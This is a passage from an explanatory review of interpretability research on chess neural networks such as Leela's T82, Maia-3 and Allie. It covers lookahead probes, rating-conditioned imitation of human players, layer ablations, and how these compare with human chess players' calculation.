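The Candidate Masters never found the short mate. They didn't mention it and hardly looked at its squares. In many forgotten puzzles, T82 ranks the right move first at layer 12 or 13, supported by information about the third ply, but ranks it lower in later layers. Limited attention explains the players' failure, since a person can look at only part of the board at a time. T82's heads process all 64 squares at every layer, so a first idea can't keep them from any part of the board.

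The human players and T82 also differ in the moves they choose instead. In the smothered-mate position, the players chose a famous queen sacrifice and missed a quiet queen move that prepares mate. T82 mostly does the opposite, rejecting a sacrifice for a quiet move. The position with the queen sacrifice on h6 is an exception among the human examples. The players' familiar solution still won by force, so missing the short mate only delayed the win, and Sheridan and Reingold's experts did not play the familiar move when it was a mistake. T82's replacement moves lose in both of the examples above.

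The closest human parallel is the third experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, which tested plans instead of combinations. Twelve specialists in one opening saw three similar positions with Black to move. In the first, pushing a pawn to g5 is the right plan. In the second, a white bishop stands on e2 instead of d3, and the plan is bad. In the third, the bishop is still on e2 but a knight has also moved, and the plan is good again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan in the third position, and none of the seven other players did.

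Most of the players named the right plan in the third position but rejected it because of the bishop on e2, which had ruled the plan out before. As in a forgotten puzzle, the right idea was available, but a rule that usually works outweighed it. The successful grandmasters weren't satisfied with the other plans either, so they went back to the pawn push and examined it more closely. T82 can't do that in one forward pass, though Leela's search does something similar when it returns to a move that the policy head ranked low.

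Skill helped in all three human experiments, and Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in every Leela network they examined, so a first check would be whether the stronger networks forget fewer. A more direct comparison would run the smothered-mate position through the logit lens. Both mates begin with the same queen check, so the analysis would have to start after Black's reply. T82's failure would resemble the opening specialists' if the short mate led at some layer and then lost to the smothered mate, and the Candidate Masters' if the short mate never led.

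## Networks trained to play like humans at different skill levels

Leela's network learned to reproduce the results of a search, but a similar network can learn from human games. Training rewards it for choosing the move a person played, good or bad, and its inputs can include that person's rating to indicate their strength. Researchers can study such a network by changing its internal values, but it may be a poor substitute for a human player. Training rewards only the move, so the network can match a person's move without reaching it as the person did.

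McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained Maia, the first well-known set of networks of this kind. Each of the nine networks was trained on Lichess games by players near one rating, from 1100 to 1900. Maia's lowest accuracy at predicting human moves was 46%, when the 1900 network predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. No version of Stockfish or Leela that they tested exceeded 46% at any level. Adding a tree search made Maia's predictions worse, presumably because search finds better moves than club players do.

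### Maia-3 and its rating input

Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues describe in their May 2026 paper, has the same design as their strong Leela network, Leela-CF. They call this design Chessformer. Like T82, Maia-3 uses one token per square, scores a move from its source and target squares, and adjusts its attention weights to the position. It has only eight layers and comes in three sizes, with 5, 23 and 79 million parameters.

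The training data are blitz games played on Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. Monroe and colleagues took up to 32 positions from each game and dropped moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, because such moves tend to be erratic. They sorted the games into 22 rating bands and sampled the bands about equally, so that the many games between average players would not dominate. The value head learned to predict the result of the human game. The code page for CSSLab's *Maia-3* warns users not to read its output as an engine's evaluation.

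The rating enters as a mixture of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000. For a player rated $k$, the input is

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}$$

The vector for a 1500-rated player is 70% the weak vector and 30% the strong one, and the vector for a 2500-rated player is half of each. The network attaches the player's vector, and another for the opponent, to all 64 squares. Its weights are the same at every rating, so researchers can change the strength of the player it imitates while keeping the position fixed.

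### How often it finds the human move

Monroe and colleagues tested Maia-3 on 884,049 positions from 2022 Lichess blitz games, excluding openings and time trouble. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues built this test set for their own network, Allie, in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024). The comparison also includes Maia-2, a single network that replaced the nine original Maia networks.

| Network | Parameters | Search | Human move predicted |
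|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, largest | 79 million | No | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, middle | 23 million | No | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, smallest | 5 million | No | 55.4% |
| Allie | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Allie | 355 million | No | 55.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| Maia, network nearest the player's rating | 92 million | No | 51.6% |

The results behind these averages differ by skill level. For low and intermediate ratings, Monroe and colleagues report that accuracy seems to level off at around 50%. Weaker players are inconsistent, and no network can reliably predict a choice that the same player might not repeat. Stronger players choose more consistently but for less obvious reasons, so a better network can improve more at predicting their moves. For very strong players, the largest Maia-3 is up to 5 percentage points more accurate than earlier networks without search. The researchers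 do not know whether accuracy keeps rising for players above 2600.

Making the network larger helped it imitate strong players several times more than it helped it imitate weak ones. That would make sense if strong moves depend on calculation that a small network can't reproduce, but a larger network can also store more patterns.

Adding the seven previous positions to the input also raised the smallest network's accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, with most of the gain at low ratings. A player who has just started a plan will probably continue it, even if it is a bad one. So part of Maia-3's success comes from evidence about the player, which someone choosing their own move would not need.

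### What Maia-3's layers contain

Monroe and colleagues also trained replacements for parts of two middle layers in an early version of Maia-3, much as Lin's team did for BT4. They labelled roughly the first 20 features from each layer, and only six of these features had no clear meaning. Because the features are in arbitrary order, this sample is fairer than a selected list.

The other features would be familiar to any chess player. One is active on squares where a knight could give check, another on an enemy knight that the player's bishop pins, and another on a king at risk of mate on the back row. Most describe the current position or what one move could do. The feature closest to a prediction marks squares that an enemy pawn controls or will control. This is weaker evidence of lookahead than a probe that reads the third ply, and Monroe and colleagues leave the question of how the network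 plans to later work.

They also split each attention weight into two parts. The part that depends on board geometry differs greatly from square to square but changes little between positions (a correlation of 0.77). The part that depends on the pieces changes much more between positions (a correlation of 0.23). Information in Maia-3 therefore moves partly along fixed routes, such as rook and knight moves, and partly towards whatever matters in the position.

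### Weak moves from a network that knows better

Human beginners play badly partly because they lack knowledge. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same is true of Maia-2 when its rating input is low. They collected more than a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones, then trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes' average accuracy was about 96% and varied by only about half a percentage point across ratings.

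The information was therefore present when the network blundered. To test whether the network could use it, the team retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal values into move scores, and made a separate version for each concept. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the new layer only on internal values from the highest rating, the share of best moves at the lowest was still 80.0%.

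These figures partly reflect how the team chose the positions. Each new layer trained on positions where one concept decides the best move, so a layer for threats to the queen could do well just by rescuing the queen. On positions governed by other concepts, the retrained layers mostly did worse than the original. Separately, strengthening features linked to the concept raised the share of best moves to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. This recovery is smaller, but it is better evidence that the original final layer can act on the concept.

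In both Maia-2 at low ratings and T82's forgotten puzzles, a network contains useful information but plays a move that doesn't use it. Weak human players, by contrast, can lack the information altogether. Chase and Simon's beginner didn't have their master's chunks, and different instructions would not have supplied them. However, people also overlook things they know, as the four-in-a-row players did, so a blunder by Maia-2 may be more like an oversight than ignorance.

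### Higher ratings and deeper layers

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, changed Maia-3's rating input and measured which layers its choice of move depends on. The version he tested has 23 million parameters and eight layers, each with 16 attention heads. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher.

He took positions from Lichess games in which a piece can fork the enemy king and queen. There were 500 positions for each of four pieces: pawn, bishop, knight and rook. For every position he removed the output of each head in turn and recorded how far the fork's score changed, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. He then calculated the average layer, weighted by the size of the changes:

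$$\text{centre} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_{\ell} m_\ell}$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the sum of the absolute changes from removing each head in layer $\ell$. Suppose $m_2$ and $m_6$ are both 1 and the other layers' totals are 0. The centre is then layer 4. If $m_6$ rises to 3, the centre moves to layer 5, although the network relies on layer 2 as much as before.

The main analysis kept only positions where the fork was the network's first choice at every rating. The centre moved deeper at each of the 18 rating steps for all four pieces. For rook forks, it went from about 3.1 to 3.6, with layers numbered 0 to 7. The table sums Litman's individual steps within three ranges.

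| Fork by | Positions | Shift in layers, 700 to 1100 | 1100 to 1800 | 1800 to 2500 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 261 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Bishop | 243 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Knight | 368 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Rook | 238 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.52 |

Shuffling the ratings within each position 1,000 times never produced shifts this large (reported p < 0.001 for each piece). Litman then used the logit lens to find the point in the network where the fork reaches 75% of its final score. That point also came later as the rating rose, so the result does not depend on removing heads.

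He checked whether the centre moves simply because the network becomes surer of the fork. As the rating rises, the probability of the best alternative move in the same positions falls from about 14% to between 6% and 9%, but its centre still moves 0.22 to 0.29 layers deeper. Blunders that leave a piece hanging also become less likely, and their centre moves 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper. Confidence therefore doesn't explain the shift. But roughly a quarter of a layer of the shift occurs for good and bad moves alike, so the effect specific to forks is smaller.

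### Whether deeper layers mean deeper calculation

Litman compares his result with van Opheusden and colleagues' finding that people plan further ahead as they gain experience. Both results involve greater depth, but Litman measured depth in layers, while van Opheusden's group measured it in plies. A layer is a step in the network's computation and need not correspond to a move on the board.

His puzzle results are evidence against treating one as the other. For each type of Lichess puzzle, he compared the shift for the solution with the shift for the best alternative move in the same position.

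| Type of puzzle | Extra shift in layers |
|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | 0.51 |
| Smothered mate | 0.30 |
| Mate in one | 0.15 |
| Mate in two | 0.10 |
| Mate in three | 0.12 |
| Long solution without mate | 0.10 |
| Sacrifice | 0.01 |

A mate in three takes five plies and a mate in one takes one. If the deeper layers were calculating longer lines, the longer mate should shift more, but the shifts for the two are indistinguishable. Sacrifices show no extra shift, although T82's lookahead is easiest to detect in them.

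The changes between rating levels also don't follow the human pattern. At least about half of each total shift happens below 1100, while the think-aloud studies found that maximum search depth on hard positions kept rising up to international master level. This comparison is rough because the ratings come from different pools.

Head 8 in layer 2 (L2H8) contributes about the same amount to forks at every rating. Two later heads, L5H2 and L7H12, become four to eight times as important for knight forks and account for 30% of the total change at 2500. L5H2 seems to link a valuable piece to squares from which a knight could fork it and another piece. Litman suggests that higher ratings add specialised heads to a general early one. That is closer to learning finer patterns than to looking further ahead. However, he identified the heads' roles from their attention in one position.

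Maia-3 could still look further ahead at higher ratings. Litman measured only which heads affect the first move's score and did not look for information about later moves. He also describes no puzzle filter like Jenner and colleagues', so the network may fail some of his puzzles or solve them from a simple cue. He reports initial signs of the same shift in the 5- and 79-million-parameter versions.

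In an earlier forum post, *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026), Litman compared another head with de Groot's masters. Head 5 of layer 5 in the smallest Maia-3 first looked like a knight-fork detector. Further tests showed that it also lowers the scores of pointless knight moves. Litman likened this to how masters think, because he believes they stand out for dismissing bad moves quickly. But de Groot's club players also ignored most legal moves, often including the winning one in Position A. Litman tested this head only at a high rating, so the post doesn't show whether it does less when the network imitates weaker players.

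### Allie and human thinking time

Zhang and colleagues built Allie to imitate both the moves people play and how long they think. Its network processes a game as a sequence of moves, as a language model processes text, and was trained on 91 million Lichess blitz games. It predicts the next move, how many seconds a human would take over it, and the likely result. Predicted and actual times correlate at 0.697, so the prediction accounts for about half of the variation in thinking time. Players tend to think longer where thought helps, so the predicted time is a rough guide to where a search would be useful.

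Allie then runs a tree search whose size depends on the predicted time. The number of rounds is

$$N = \lfloor c \cdot t \rfloor$$

where $t$ is the predicted time and $c$ is a constant chosen so that the average is 50 rounds a move. If the network expects a person to take twice as long, the search runs for twice as many rounds. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran a version that always uses 50 rounds.

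Allie and the original Maia played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The study grouped opponents by rating and measured how far each program's performance was from its opponents' average rating.

| Program | Average gap in rating points | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, network nearest the player's rating | 146 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 2136 |
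| Allie, 50 rounds every move | 80 | 2318 |
| Allie, rounds set by predicted thinking time | 49 | 2528 |

Allie performed 210 points better against the strongest opponents when it concentrated its search on the positions where people think longest, using the same average amount of computation. The search also improved its predictions of human moves, but only for players rated 2300 and above. This fits the view that strong players calculate even in blitz, but doesn't prove it, because Maia-3, which doesn't search, predicts strong players' moves better than Allie does.

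Allie's search does not model human calculation either. A person who examines one or two positions before a blitz move does not run 50 rounds of Monte Carlo tree search. Some opponents complained that Allie thought for a long time when there was only one reasonable move.

### The same move by a different route

The two versions of Allie with search both predict 55.9% of human moves, but they are 210 points apart against 2500-rated players. Two programs can therefore have the same move-matching score even when they choose moves in very different ways and this affects their results. The score counts an obvious recapture the same as a sacrifice that only a calculating player would find.

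Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, provide another reason for caution. They took BT4, the Leela network whose features Lin's team studied, and froze its weights. Then they added a second branch that reads a written description of the players and adjusts the values passing through BT4's layers. After training on human games, the combined system was competitive with networks built specifically to predict human moves. Much of its machinery had learned from search, and yet it can predict what a club player will do. (The added branch is large enough to change a great deal of the computation, so BT4 alone does not deserve all the credit.)

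The future-move tests that Jenner and colleagues ran on Leela would give more direct evidence of how a network trained on human games chooses its moves, but a literature search found no study that had run them on one. Jiao and colleagues used 172 concepts that all describe the current board, and they name multi-move planning as future work.

Maia-3 is well suited to the test because CSSLab has published its weights and its tokens correspond to squares, so researchers could patch the square of a later move as Jenner and colleagues did in T82. Maia-2 is harder to test this way because its tokens do not correspond to squares. Jenner and colleagues had to retrain T82 to work without past positions, but Monroe and colleagues already hid some or all of the history in 5% of Maia-3's training examples.

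Maia-3's rating input would allow an experiment that is not possible with T82. Researchers could take puzzles that Maia-3 solves at 2500 and fails at 1100, and check at both ratings whether a probe can read the third ply and whether patching its square changes the first move. If the probe worked at both ratings but patching mattered only at 2500, Maia-3 would still be looking ahead at 1100 but not using the result to choose its move, which would match what Jiao and colleagues found for simpler concepts. If the probe failed at 1100, Maia-3 would be imitating weaker players partly by looking less far ahead.
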